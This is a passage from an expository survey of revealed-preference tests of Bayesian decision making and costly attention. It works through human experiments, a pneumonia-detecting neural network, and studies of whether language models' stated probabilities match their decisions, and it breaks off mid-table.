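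Suppose a subject knows that an urn contains mostly red or mostly blue balls. The experimenter shows her a red ball, and she guesses that the urn is mostly blue. This apparent mistake would be sensible if she thought the experimenter was choosing balls to mislead her. That explanation is much less plausible if she draws the ball herself. Shmaya and Yariv find that updating has testable implications again when the experimental procedure restricts what subjects can believe about how it works, for instance because the information is generated during the experiment.

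Caplin and Martin avoid the same difficulty by assuming rational expectations.

### Several people who see the same evidence

Deb and Renou (2021) derive a test by assuming instead that several people see the same evidence and so have the same beliefs. The observer sees only these people's choices and doesn't know the prior, the evidence, the states or the strength of each person's preferences. In the basic version there are two states and two actions, and everyone agrees which action is right in each state.

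Their example has two employers who read the same applications and want to interview only productive candidates. The applicants are three men and three women:

| Invited by | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Both employers | Man 1 | Woman 3 |
| Employer 1 only | Man 2 | none |
| Employer 2 only | none | Woman 2 |
| Neither employer | Man 3 | Woman 1 |

Each employer invites a candidate if the probability that the candidate is productive is above some threshold. If the employers share beliefs and each applies one threshold to all candidates, then Employer 1 must have the lower threshold, because only Employer 1 invites Man 2. But Employer 2 must also have the lower threshold, because only Employer 2 invites Woman 2. The data therefore show that the two assumptions cannot both hold.

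Deb and Renou prove that reversals of this kind are the only possible violation. If there are none, the people who choose a given action in one case always include, or are included in, those who choose it in any other case. The observer can then rank everyone by threshold and find a shared belief for each case that separates those who chose the action from those who didn't. (The choices must be strictly optimal, since otherwise everyone could be indifferent all the time.)

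In the example, the men's applications pass the test when taken alone, and so do the women's. The data are therefore consistent with employers who share beliefs but use different thresholds for men and women. Employer 2 is stricter than Employer 1 with men and more lenient with women. Deb and Renou treat this as suggestive evidence of discrimination. The test needs no information about how good the candidates were.

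The result depends on the employers having the same evidence. If Employer 2 had a private reference for Woman 2, the reversal would not be evidence about thresholds. Deb and Renou note that any set of choices passes the test if private signals are unrestricted. They also study an intermediate case, in which people's private signals always point the same way but differ in strength. This case is testable if the state stays the same over time, but not if it can change. The test therefore suits judges on the same panel better than doctors who examine patients separately.

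### Spending on bets at known prices

Another approach uses purchases instead of repeated decisions. A *state-contingent claim* pays a fixed amount if a particular state occurs and nothing otherwise. Someone with a budget chooses how many claims to buy on each state, and the observer records the prices and quantities over several purchases.

In *Savage in the Market*, Echenique and Saito (2015) characterise the purchases that fit subjective expected utility. The hypothesis is that the person has a fixed probability μ_s for each state s and an increasing, concave utility u for money, and spends each budget to maximise Σ_s μ_s u(x_s), where x_s is the payoff in state s. Concavity means that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. The probabilities need not be accurate, but they must stay the same from one purchase to the next, so the hypothesis concerns betting on given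 beliefs, not learning from new information.

If the utility function is smooth and the person buys some of every claim, the best purchase satisfies

μ_s u′(x_s) = λp_s.

Here p_s is the price of the claim on state s, u′ is the utility of an extra dollar, and λ is how much the person values having a bit more to spend. The observer knows only the prices and payoffs, so the test has to combine purchases in a way that cancels μ and λ.

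Suppose there are claims on rain and on dry weather, each paying $1. A person makes these two purchases:

| | Price of rain claim | Price of dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First purchase | 60 cents | 30 cents | 4 | 2 |
| Second purchase | 30 cents | 60 cents | 5 | 6 |

In the first purchase, the person buys more rain claims than dry claims, although rain claims cost twice as much. With concave utility, an extra dollar is worth no more when the person already has $4 than when they have $2, so they would pay the higher price only if they thought rain was at least twice as likely as dry weather. By the same argument, they would make the second purchase only if they thought dry weather was at least twice as likely as rain, so no fixed probabilities fit both purchases.

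With two states and two purchases, Echenique and Saito's axiom consists of two requirements. Both have the same conclusion, that the price of a rain claim relative to a dry one must be no higher in the first purchase than in the second. It has to hold if either

- the person buys more rain claims than dry ones in the first purchase, and more dry claims than rain ones in the second; or
- the person buys more rain claims in the first purchase than in the second, and more dry claims in the second than in the first.

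(The purchases can go in either order.) The example violates the first requirement. It doesn't violate the second, because the person buys more of both claims in the second purchase.

The general axiom covers any number of states and purchases. Make a list of pairs of payoffs, with the larger payoff first in each pair. Each state must appear as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones, and so must each purchase. For every such list, the axiom requires

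Π_i (p_i / p′_i) ≤ 1,

where p_i is the price of the claim that gave the larger payoff in pair i, and p′_i is the price of the claim that gave the smaller one. Balancing the states cancels the probabilities, and balancing the purchases cancels the values of λ. Echenique and Saito call this the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility. They prove that it holds if and only if some fixed probabilities and some concave utility function explain all the purchases.

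A linear programme can check the axiom even though there are infinitely many lists. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using this test to evaluate language models, and also measures how badly a set of purchases fails it. The measure is the largest fraction e for which the axiom holds when one payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by e. For the two purchases above, e is 5/6, because 6 then no longer counts as larger than 5 and the violation disappears.

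### When money matters more in some states

The rain example assumed that a dollar is worth the same in both kinds of weather. If the person's roof leaks, they may need $4 urgently when it rains and have little use for a fifth dollar. That would explain both purchases without any change in beliefs.

Echenique and Saito also characterise this weaker hypothesis, in which each state has its own concave utility function. The axiom is the same except that both payoffs in each pair must come from the same state. With two states and two purchases, only the second requirement above remains, and the example satisfies it.

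Some purchases fail even this weaker test. Suppose the person buys 3 rain claims and 6 dry ones in the second purchase. Rain claims have become cheaper relative to dry ones and the person is spending more in total, yet buys fewer rain claims and more dry ones. A leaking roof cannot explain this, because no pair of concave utility functions can. Andrews's measure falls to 1/2 for these purchases.

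For a choice-probability table, by contrast, the test ruled out almost nothing once utility was allowed to depend on the state. Prices make the test stronger because they show how much of one payoff the person could have exchanged for another, and the observer sees how the person responds to different rates of exchange. But beliefs and state-dependent utilities are as hard to tell apart with prices as they were with the table.

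### What people do with such bets

Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Saito had already tested subjective expected utility in markets. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) describes their experiments with students in a laboratory and with a large panel.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It reanalyses an experiment in which 154 subjects each divided a budget among three claims 50 times, at widely varying prices. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of one-third, but not how the remaining two-thirds was split between the other two states. At the end, the experimenters paid each subject for one randomly chosen round.

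The design can detect a preference for bets with known probabilities, which Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Suppose the claim on the state with a known probability of one-third always has the middle price, while the claims on the other two states take turns at being the cheapest. Suppose also that a subject buys more of the known claim than of the cheapest one both times. A person with fixed probabilities would do this only if they thought each of the other two states had a probability below one-third, which is impossible because those probabilities add up to two-thirds.

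Only 20 of the 154 subjects made choices that perfectly fit the maximisation of any utility function, and none perfectly fit expected-utility maximisation. Perfect consistency over 50 choices is hard to achieve, so Dembo and colleagues also give each subject a score. The score is the largest fraction by which one can multiply every budget and have the remaining comparisons fit the theory. A score of 0.9 means the subject wasted up to 10% of the budget through inconsistent choices.

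| Theory | Subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| One set of equal probabilities, but not necessarily expected utility | 44.8% |
| Extra weight on the better or worse of the two uncertain payoffs | 39.6% |
| The better of the previous two for each subject | 50.0% |
| A broad class that allows attitudes to unknown probabilities | 68.2% |

Unlike Echenique and Saito's axiom, these tests do not require utility to be concave. They assume the two unknown states are equally likely, but allowing other probabilities made little difference.

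The averages hide large differences between people. One subject spent almost the same amount on each claim every time, as someone with logarithmic utility would, and scored 0.991 for expected utility. Another bought almost equal numbers of the two uncertain claims, which made the payoff nearly the same whichever of the two corresponding states occurred. This subject scored 0.660 for expected utility but 0.928 for the broad class in the last row.

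Unknown probabilities do not make people noticeably less consistent with expected utility, so they are unlikely to explain its poor fit here. Dembo and colleagues compare these subjects with 168 others who did the same task knowing that every state had a probability of one-third, and the scores for expected utility were very similar. Unknown probabilities do seem to change which other theories might do better, since they give theories of attitudes to ambiguity more to explain.

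### What each test assumes

The tests differ mainly in what the observer must know or assume:

| Data | State in each case | Prior | Utility | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice-probability table | recorded | known | known or restricted | not needed |
| Action frequencies | not recorded | known, or inferred from the utilities | known | not needed |
| Prize frequencies across menus | not recorded | unknown | unknown, but the same in every menu | not needed |
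| One person's sequence of choices | not recorded | unknown | known | not needed |
| Choices by people with shared evidence | not recorded | unknown, but shared | known only as to which action is right in each state | not needed |
| Purchases of claims | not needed | unknown, but fixed | unknown, but concave | known |

An observer who doesn't see the states usually has to know more about the utilities. The test of shared evidence largely avoids this, but it requires an assumption about information, which Caplin and Martin leave unrestricted. The purchase test requires the least knowledge of beliefs and tastes, but it doesn't test learning at all. A doctor who ignores how rare an illness is when reading a scan could still pass it by betting consistently on the mistaken belief that results.

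## How is the test run on a finite sample, and what have experiments found?

The inequalities apply to true probabilities, but an experiment can only estimate these from the shares observed in a limited number of choices. A perfect Bayesian can fail the test by chance, and a poor decision maker can pass it, so the observer has to work out how far chance could have moved the estimates.

### How precise is an estimated margin?

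Call the left side of a NIAS inequality its *margin*, m. Each choice in the sample contributes u(a,ω) − u(b,ω) if the person took action a and zero if they took another action, and the estimated margin is the average of these contributions. If the N choices are independent, the counts in the cells of the table follow a multinomial distribution, and the standard error of the margin is

√( [Σ_ω P(a,ω)(u(a,ω) − u(b,ω))² − m²] / N ).

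Suppose Table B came from only 100 patients. With utilities of 1 and 0, the 24 ill patients whom Doctor B treated contribute +1 each, the 35 healthy patients he treated contribute −1 each, and the other 41 contribute nothing. The margin is −0.11, with a standard error of √((0.59 − 0.012)/100), or about 0.076, so it is 1.4 standard errors below zero. A doctor whose true margin was exactly zero would do at least this badly about 7% of the time. With 400 patients and the same shares, the margin would be 2.9 standard errors below zero, which bad luck could not plausibly explain.

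Much of this uncertainty comes from estimating the prior from the same patients. An observer who already knows that 30% of patients are ill can estimate the treatment rate separately among the ill and the healthy and weight the two rates by the prior. For Doctor B, this reduces the standard error for 100 patients from 0.076 to 0.047. The margin is then 2.3 standard errors below zero, so 100 patients are enough.

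Both calculations assume that the choices are independent. We usually learn less about a group from 50 choices by one subject than from one choice by each of 50 subjects, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. Researchers who pool subjects therefore *cluster* the standard errors, which means allowing for correlation among each subject's choices.

### Rejecting the hypothesis and confirming it

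A sample may fail to refute the hypothesis without giving it much support. If the observer estimates the whole table from a sample of 50 patients, Doctor A's margin for treating is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.086. The margin is positive, but a doctor whose true margin was slightly negative could easily have produced it. Doctor A passes if the observer requires clear evidence of a violation to fail a doctor, but not if the observer requires clear evidence that the inequality holds to pass one.

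Dean and Neligh use both standards. When they pool their subjects' choices, which number in the thousands, the test is passed only if the data rule out a violation. When they test individuals, they assume the inequality holds unless the violation is significant. A pass in the pooled data is therefore better evidence than a pass by any one subject.

The number of inequalities also matters. To confirm NIAS, the observer must show that every margin is positive, so confirmation depends on the least certain one. A single clearly negative margin is enough to reject NIAS, but if the observer checks many margins, a few may look negative by chance, so the standard for "clearly negative" has to be stricter.

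### Resampling and joint tests

The *bootstrap* replaces the formula for the standard error with a simulation. The observer repeatedly draws 100 patients at random from the 100 in the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the margin each time. For Doctor B, the margin is zero or above in about 8% of the resamples. To account for clustering, the observer draws subjects, each with all their choices, instead of single choices.

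Dewan and Neligh (2020), in *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention*, used the bootstrap to test people who judged how many dots were on a screen. For each subject and each answer, they drew 499 resamples of the true numbers of dots. They rejected NIAS for a subject only if at least one answer matched the most common true number in fewer than 5% of its resamples.

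Suppose a subject answered "40" twenty times, and there were 40 dots on six of those occasions and 41 on eight. The margin is negative, but the subject passes because 40 would still be the most common number in roughly a quarter of the resamples. Caplin and colleagues describe the rule differently, as requiring that no more than 5% of the resamples fail. Under that rule, the data would have to confirm that 40 was the most common number, and this subject would fall far short because roughly three quarters of the resamples would fail.

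A *Wald test* considers all the inequalities together. It measures how far the estimated margins are from the nearest margins that would satisfy every inequality:

W = min_{m ≥ 0} (m̂ − m)ᵀ V⁻¹ (m̂ − m).

Here m̂ is the list of estimated margins, m is any list of nonnegative margins, and V is the covariance matrix of the estimates. If every estimated margin is positive, W is zero. With a single inequality, W is the square of the number of standard errors by which the estimated margin falls below zero. If the observer estimates the prior from the sample, W is 2.1 for Doctor B with 100 patients and 8.4 with 400.

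The 5% cut-off for one inequality is about 2.7, instead of the 3.8 used in an ordinary test, because half of all samples fall on the permitted side and give W = 0 when the true margin is zero. With several inequalities, the cut-off also depends on how the estimates are correlated.

In the experiments that Caplin and colleagues examine, only the size of the reward changes, so NIS requires equal accuracy at every reward. They can test this with an ordinary Wald test for equality, and they reject NIS if accuracy differs significantly between rewards.

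### The size of a violation

A large enough sample can make a trivial violation statistically significant. Caplin and colleagues therefore propose two indices that measure how much the decision maker could have gained. Let A_i be the expected utility of the actual choices in problem i, and let M_i be what a person who always knew the state would get. As before, V(i,j) is the value in problem i of what the person learned in problem j. The Improvability Difference Index is

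IDI = max_{i,j} (V(i,j) − A_i) / M_i.

It is zero if the choices satisfy NIS, and otherwise gives the largest possible gain as a share of the fully informed maximum. The Improvability Efficiency Index, IEI, is the largest number ε between 0 and 1 for which

A_i ≥ ε V(i,j) for every pair of problems i and j.

An IEI of 0.9 means that in the worst case the person got 90% of what they could have got by switching.

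The indices can also measure violations of NIAS in a single problem. Doctor B is right for 59% of patients and would be right for 70% after the best switch. The IDI is therefore 0.11 and the IEI is 0.59/0.70, or 0.84. These figures are the same whether the table describes 100 patients or 10,000, although the evidence for a violation is much stronger with 10,000.

In Experiment 1.2 of Dean and Neligh's published paper, people guessed whether a screen held 49 or 51 red balls. The largest gain would have come from using the information they gathered when the reward was 95 points in the task where it was only 5. Their actual choices in that task were worth 3.34 points, and the better information would have raised this to 3.77, out of a maximum of 5. The IDI is therefore (3.77 − 3.34)/5 = 0.086. Caplin and colleagues give 8.6% in their text but 0.17 in their summary table, about twice what their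 formula yields. Their IEI of 0.89 agrees with the formula.

### Adding up twenty numbers

Caplin and Martin ran the first experiment designed around NIAS for their 2011 paper. Each of 36 subjects saw three options on a screen, each consisting of 20 numbers, and had to choose the option with the largest sum without a calculator or paper. The best option was worth $8 and the others $4. In a third of the 36 rounds, the three options were equally likely to be the best. In another third, the first option had about a 40% chance of being the best, and in the rest about 46%. The other two options shared the remaining probability equally, and the subjects knew all this.

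Leaving out ties, the subjects chose the best option in 54% of 1,264 rounds. If they prefer $8 to $4, NIAS requires that whenever they chose an option, it was the best one at least as often as each of the others was. There are six such inequalities for each prior, and the pooled data satisfied all 18. The closest call came when the first option had a 46% chance:

| Chosen option | Share of rounds | First was best | Second was best | Third was best |
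|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 54% | 19% | 27% |
| Second | 16% | 26% | 44% | 29% |
| Third | 14% | 17% | 23% | 60% |

When subjects chose the second option, it was the best one 44% of the time, and the third was the best 29% of the time. The second row covers only about 68 of the 422 rounds with this prior, so the difference of 0.15 has a standard error of √((0.73 − 0.02)/68), or about 0.10, and is about 1.5 standard errors above zero. Using the announced prior raises this to about 1.6, though clustering by subject could lower it. The other difference in that row, between 44% and 26%, is 1.8 standard errors above zero, and the remaining 16 differences are all at least 2.8 standard errors above zero. The experiment gives good support to 16 of the inequalities and weaker support to the other two.

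People who clicked at random would have failed this test. With the 46% prior, when they chose the second option, the first would have been best 46% of the time and the second only 27%. To pass, the subjects needed evidence before choosing an option other than the first, and the table shows that they had some.

The subjects also responded strongly to the prior. As the first option's chance of being the best rose from 33% to 40% and then 46%, the share of rounds in which they chose it rose from 32% to 57% and then 70%. With each prior, they did better than if they had always chosen the first option. (Caplin and Martin list success rates of 54%, 52% and 56% for the three priors, but their other tables imply about 52%, 56% and 53%, so the rows may be in the wrong order.) Position had a smaller effect. When all three options were equally likely to be the best, the subjects chose the second in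 38% of rounds and the third in 30%, a significant difference.

### Do people see better when they are paid more?

Caplin and colleagues' 2026 paper applies NIAS, NIAC and NIS to five tasks from three earlier studies. All of them vary the chance of winning a fixed sum.

Two of the tasks come from Dean and Neligh. One is the task of judging red and blue balls. In the other, 55 subjects saw seven equations and had to say whether three or four were correct, for either 5 or 95 points.

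The third task comes from *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* (Caplin, Csaba and colleagues, 2018). Online workers saw 24 polygons with seven to ten sides and had to say whether more of them had seven sides or nine. The difference was one, two, three or six shapes, depending on the subject, and a right answer earned a 0 to 32% chance of winning $10. The 2026 analysis leaves out the unrewarded rounds, but the 32,560 choices listed in its table seem to include them, since that total is exactly 40 rounds for each of 814 subjects. Without them, about 26,000 choices remain.

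The last two tasks come from Dewan and Neligh. The same 81 subjects counted between 38 and 42 dots in one task and judged whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees in the other. They did each task 100 times, and their chance of winning $10 or $20 varied from 1% to 100%, with a different chance each time. Caplin and colleagues group these rewards into quarters.

Dividing the expected utilities they report by the rewards gives the accuracy at each level. The table uses the corrected IDI for the balls:

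| Task | Accuracy, from lowest to highest reward | NIAS | NIAC | NIS | IDI | IEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | 67%, 71%, 72%, 75% | pass | pass | rejected | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Equations | 83%, 84% | pass | pass | not rejected | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Polygons | 63%, 66%, 66%, 66%, 69%, 68% | pass | fail | rejected | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Dots | 48%, 54%, 64%, 71% | pass | pass | rejected | 0.24 | 0.67 |
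| Angles | 45%, 44%, 46%, 44% | pass | fail | not rejected | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The NIS results come from a statistical test, and all three rejections are significant at the 1% level. The NIAS and NIAC results appear to depend only on whether the estimates satisfy the inequalities, so they need more cautious interpretation.

NIAC fails for the polygons because accuracy fell by about one point when the reward doubled from 16 to 32. Each subject made only two choices at the highest reward, and the fall is not significant (p = 0.21, so chance alone would produce a fall at least this large 21% of the time). NIAC fails for the angles also because of small falls, none of them significant. The original paper on the polygons reports that its data pass simple tests for the existence of a cost function, and the later "fail" is weak evidence against that.

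When the sessions are separated by prize, NIAS also fails once, for angles with the $10 prize. Five answers and four levels of reward give 80 inequalities, and each answer was chosen about 200 times at each level, so one or two negative estimates would not be surprising even if NIAS held.

The failures of NIS are much harder to attribute to chance. For the balls, accuracy was higher at the higher reward in all six comparisons. Some of these comparisons are weak evidence by themselves. For example, the rise from 67% to 71% between 5 and 40 points has a p-value of 0.03. If all the choices were independent, the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points and the p-value would be below 0.001. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, presumably because each subject's choices are correlated.

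The test on the equations does not reject, but it also confirms little. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points, and the p-value of 0.19 implies a standard error of about 1.8 points. The data are therefore consistent with no true rise or with one of up to about five points. Accuracy was already above 80% at the lower reward, so there was less room for improvement.

The angle task gives better evidence of a limit on accuracy that money does not change. The same people who raised their accuracy by 24 points when counting dots showed no improvement when judging angles. The IDI of 0.02 for angles is about what chance would produce. The index takes the largest gain among all the comparisons and can never be negative, so it is almost always above zero in a finite sample. With about 2,000 choices at each of four levels and a constant accuracy of 45%, the gap between the best and worst levels would average about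 0.02.

Caplin and colleagues suggest that effort helps with dots because people can recount them, whereas they can't check an angle by looking harder. The polygon results fit this explanation fairly well. When the difference was six shapes, accuracy rose from 72% at the lowest reward to 80% at the highest. When it was one shape, accuracy rose from 58% to at most 63%, then fell back to 59% at the highest reward. But accuracy that barely changes with reward doesn't prove that a limit is fixed, since a much larger prize might still have raised it.

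### Which cost of attention?

The pooled data on the balls satisfy NIAC, so some cost of attention can explain them, but a cost proportional to mutual information cannot. Under such a cost, accuracy p at reward s must satisfy

ln(p/(1 − p)) = s/κ,

where κ measures how costly information is. Accuracy of 67% at 5 points makes the left side about 0.7. At 95 points it should be 19 times as large, which would mean fewer than one error in 500,000 guesses. The subjects were actually wrong a quarter of the time.

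Dean and Neligh find the same pattern in individuals. This matters because pooling could distort the comparison by averaging people who hardly look with people who count every ball. In 221 comparisons, each between two rewards for the same subject, accuracy rose significantly too slowly for this cost function in 66 cases and too fast in 8. In the published version of their paper, a more general cost function that allows a more flexible response to rewards fits best.

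### Results for individual subjects

Pooling can hide failures by individuals, so the individual results are a useful check. Of the 52 people who judged the balls, 81% had no significant violation of either NIAS or NIAC. One subject violated NIAS, and nine violated NIAC, meaning their accuracy fell significantly at higher rewards. If everyone's accuracy were constant, a test at the 5% level would flag only two or three people by chance, so at least some of the nine probably did get worse. Each subject completed all the guesses at one reward level before moving to the next, with the levels in random order, so tiredness could explain a fall if the high rewards came late.

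The dots task is harder to analyse person by person because each subject saw each reward only once, so their accuracy at any reward is either 0 or 100%. Applied literally, NIAC would hold only for subjects who were always wrong up to some reward and always right above it. Dewan and Neligh instead fit a smooth curve to each subject's results and test whether the fit becomes significantly worse when the curve is not allowed to fall as the reward rises. They reject NIAC for four of the 81 subjects and NIAS for seven others, leaving 70 whose choices are consistent with a cost of attention.

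Only 42 of those 70 clearly improved as the reward rose. The other 28 may have a fixed capacity, or may respond too weakly to detect in 100 choices. So although NIS fails in the pooled data for dots, this doesn't mean that everyone adjusts their attention.

### What a pass is worth when the odds are even

The ball, equation and polygon tasks all have two equally likely states and the same reward for either right answer, so anyone who is right at least half the time satisfies NIAS. A subject who makes 50 guesses at one reward level would have to be right less than about 36% of the time for a violation to be statistically significant. Someone who ignores base rates or overrates every piece of evidence will still pass. Passing therefore shows little more than that people did not tend to choose the answer their information counted against.

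The test is somewhat more demanding in the dots task. Across the trials where a subject answers "39", the true number must be 39 at least as often as it is any other number. A person who always counted one dot too few would fail, even though their answers would track the true number perfectly, because a Bayesian would have learned to add one.

Dean and Neligh varied the prior in another experiment. They asked 54 subjects whether a screen held 47 or 53 red balls, for $10, and told them that the first state had a probability of 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%. Let p be the share of correct guesses in the more likely state, q the share of wrong guesses in the other, and μ the prior probability of the more likely state. NIAS requires

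p ≥ (2μ − 1)/μ + q(1 − μ)/μ.

The pooled results were:

| Prior | q | Lowest p allowed | Actual p | Subjects with a significant violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 2% |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2% |
| 85% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 11% |

(Dean and Neligh print 0.39 as the limit for the 60% prior, but their formula gives 0.59. The subjects pass either way.)

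The subjects clearly took the prior into account. If they had ignored it and guessed at every prior as they did at even odds, with p = 0.77 and q = 0.29, they would still have passed at 60% and narrowly at 75%. They would have failed only at 85%, where passing with that q requires a p of at least 0.87. At 85%, the subjects as a group were right on the boundary between passing and failing. They were correct about 85% of the time, no more often than if they had always named the likelier state without looking at the screen. The six people (11%) who significantly violated NIAS would have been correct more often if they had done that.

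In another experiment by Dean and Neligh, 28 subjects could take a sure 50 points or an alternative that paid somewhat less in one of two equally likely states and slightly more in the other. A second problem added a bet that paid 100 points in the first state and nothing in the second. The bet gave subjects a reason to look at the screen, and looking also helped them make better use of the original alternative. In the state where that alternative paid more than 50 points, they chose it 56% of the time with the bet available, compared with 28% without it. Someone with one fixed signal could not respond this way, because a new option can only draw choices away from the old ones.

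Five of the seven NIAS margins in this experiment were clearly or fairly clearly positive. The other two were indistinguishable from zero, and one of them was slightly negative. Subjects took the safe 50 points a little more often in the state where the bet would have paid 100. Dean and Neligh suggest that the subjects may have liked the certainty of 50 points. But the points were chances of winning $20, so 50 points for sure and an even chance of 100 points both gave a 50% chance of the prize, and an expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent between them.

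## What have tests on machine-learning systems found?

Developers of machine-learning systems routinely collect the data that the test needs. For example, to evaluate a program that detects pneumonia, they run it on X-rays with known diagnoses and tabulate how often each output occurs with each diagnosis.

### A neural network that reads chest X-rays

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, tested CheXNeXt, a neural network that detects chest diseases. They retrained it to detect only pneumonia, using a public collection of 112,120 X-rays, 1.3% of which are labelled "pneumonia". A computer assigned the labels, and the researchers assumed they were correct. In their test, the state is the label and the action is the network's confidence score, which is between 0 and 1.

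The utility is also known. Engineers train such a network by choosing a *loss function*, a formula for how bad each score is in each state, and adjusting the network to make the average loss small. Here the loss is

−β log a for an X-ray with pneumonia, and −(1 − β) log(1 − a) for one without.

The loss is small when the score is close to the truth and grows without limit as a wrong score approaches certainty. The weight β sets how heavily the loss penalises low scores for patients with pneumonia relative to high scores for healthy ones. The loss function therefore provides the incentives, as money does for human subjects, and changing β changes them. The network's original developers had set β to about 0.99 to make up for the rarity of pneumonia. Caplin and colleagues trained it with weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. Because training involves chance, they repeated it about 400 times at each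 weight and averaged the scores for each X-ray.

If the probability of pneumonia is γ, the score with the lowest expected loss satisfies

a/(1 − a) = β/(1 − β) × γ/(1 − γ).

When β is 0.99, the weight multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 99. An X-ray with the average risk of 1.3% should then get a score of 56%, which would badly mislead a doctor who read it as a probability.

NIAS requires this equation to hold when γ is the revealed posterior, the share of X-rays with a given score that show pneumonia. This test is much stricter than the one in the tasks with two answers, where each answer is best for a wide range of beliefs. Since nearly every X-ray gets its own score, Caplin and colleagues sorted the scores into ten groups and plotted each group's average score against its rate of pneumonia. The points lie very close to the predicted curve at every weight, so the researchers conclude that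 the network satisfies NIAS. This result applies to scores averaged over many networks. It might not hold for one network alone, because single networks of this type are often overconfident, which would violate NIAS, and averaging is a known remedy.

The test of NIS compared what the network learned when trained with different weights on pneumonia. Each result was evaluated with the loss functions for the other weights, after the scores were converted into the best ones for the new loss. If the network had a fixed set of ways to learn and always used the best, training with a given loss function would produce the lowest value of that loss. Instead, training with a lower weight always produced lower losses, even when the loss function used for evaluation had a higher weight, so the network violates NIS. An engineer who wanted the lowest loss at a high weight would have done better to train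 with a lower weight and then rescale the scores.

The choices satisfy NIAC, so a cost of learning could explain them. The network learned more when more was at stake, as people did when they judged coloured balls for larger rewards. A network that learned nothing and gave every X-ray the same score would have an average loss of at least 0.040 at a weight of 0.7, 0.037 at 0.9 and 0.015 at 0.99, using natural logarithms. With perfect information the loss would be zero, so these figures are the most that learning could reduce it by. A lower weight on pneumonia raises the stakes because it gives more weight to the healthy, who are nearly 99% of the cases.

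Caplin and colleagues call these costs *pseudo-costs* because they need not correspond to electricity or computing time. They compare pseudo-costs to *implicit regularisation*, the theory that training behaves as if the loss included an extra penalty for complicated solutions. The NIAC result is compatible with such a penalty but only weak evidence for it, because three loss functions give only five cycles to check.

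### Recovering the objectives of language models

People who use an off-the-shelf language model don't know what loss function would describe its choices. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, try to recover one by solving the NIAS and NIAC inequalities for the utilities and the costs of information. There are many solutions, and they pick the one that satisfies the inequalities by the widest margin. They also offer a method that sets as many utilities as possible to zero, to show which state-action pairs matter most.

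In one example, a system built on the language model Llama sorts online comments into six levels, from harmless to the most extreme hate speech. Jain and Krishnamurthy recorded 200 pairs of true and chosen levels. The recovered utilities are mostly higher for choices at or near the true level, and highest for recognising the most toxic comments. But the 36 possible combinations average fewer than six observations each, so many of the frequencies must be imprecise.

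In a second example, GPT-4o-mini reads product reviews and answers three yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the reviewer would recommend the product. The state is whether the product is good or bad, based on its average rating. Each review's star rating, from one to five, defines a separate decision problem. For one-star reviews, the recovered utilities hardly differ between good and bad products, and the difference grows with the review's rating.

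The set of utilities that fit is very large. With six states, six actions and two decision problems, there are 74 unknowns and only 62 inequalities. Rescaling all the utilities and costs together, or adding a constant to all the utilities in one state, does not change whether they fit. Jain and Krishnamurthy accept that the solution with the widest margin may be far from the true utilities. For the related problem of inferring a radar's objectives from its responses, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* argues that a single estimate is not useful and that the observer should predict from the whole set.

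A more serious problem is that Jain and Krishnamurthy allow a different utility function in each decision problem, which lets almost any data pass. The quadratic-score utilities and information cost that explained Doctor C's choices can explain the choices in each problem separately, so NIAS and NIAC both hold whatever the tables contain. Requiring a positive margin excludes only special cases, such as two actions with identical revealed posteriors.

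These results therefore give little support to the conclusion that language models act as Bayesian agents with limited attention. The recovered utilities may still be a convenient summary of the choices. A real test would need utilities that are either known, as they were for the X-ray network, or the same in every problem. It would also need problems with different payoffs. In the review example, the star rating changes what the model reads, which gives it no reason to be more or less attentive.

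### Do stated probabilities explain decisions?

A language model can also state a probability, but that number may be unrelated to its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two were consistent in medical diagnosis. They gave a model the facts of a case and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same facts and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision.

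Their first condition is that, among cases with the same stated probability, the action must carry no further information about the state. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of illness, then diagnoses illness in 50 and rules it out in the other 50. If 25 of the first group and 15 of the second are ill, the stated probability is accurate on average, since 40 of the 100 are ill. But the illness rate is 50% in the first group and 30% in the second, so the model's decisions reflect information that the stated probability leaves out.

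The second condition is that choices must change with beliefs. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are relatively more valuable when the patient is ill. The observer doesn't know these relative values, so they use a linear programme to search for values that would make the shift consistent. Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for the choices to fit someone who holds the stated beliefs and roughly maximises expected utility, with some randomness. This is not a test of Bayes' rule, because the beliefs don't have to be accurate. A model that always stated half the correct probability could pass.

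The four settings were structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The first two used real patient records, and the other two used probability models built by a paediatric expert. Yamin and colleagues used 200 cases in each setting to test three models released in 2025: GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

All 16 combinations of model and setting significantly violated the first condition. To measure the size of the violations, Yamin and colleagues predicted each diagnosis from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the average squared error (a negative figure means that the prediction got worse):

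| | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
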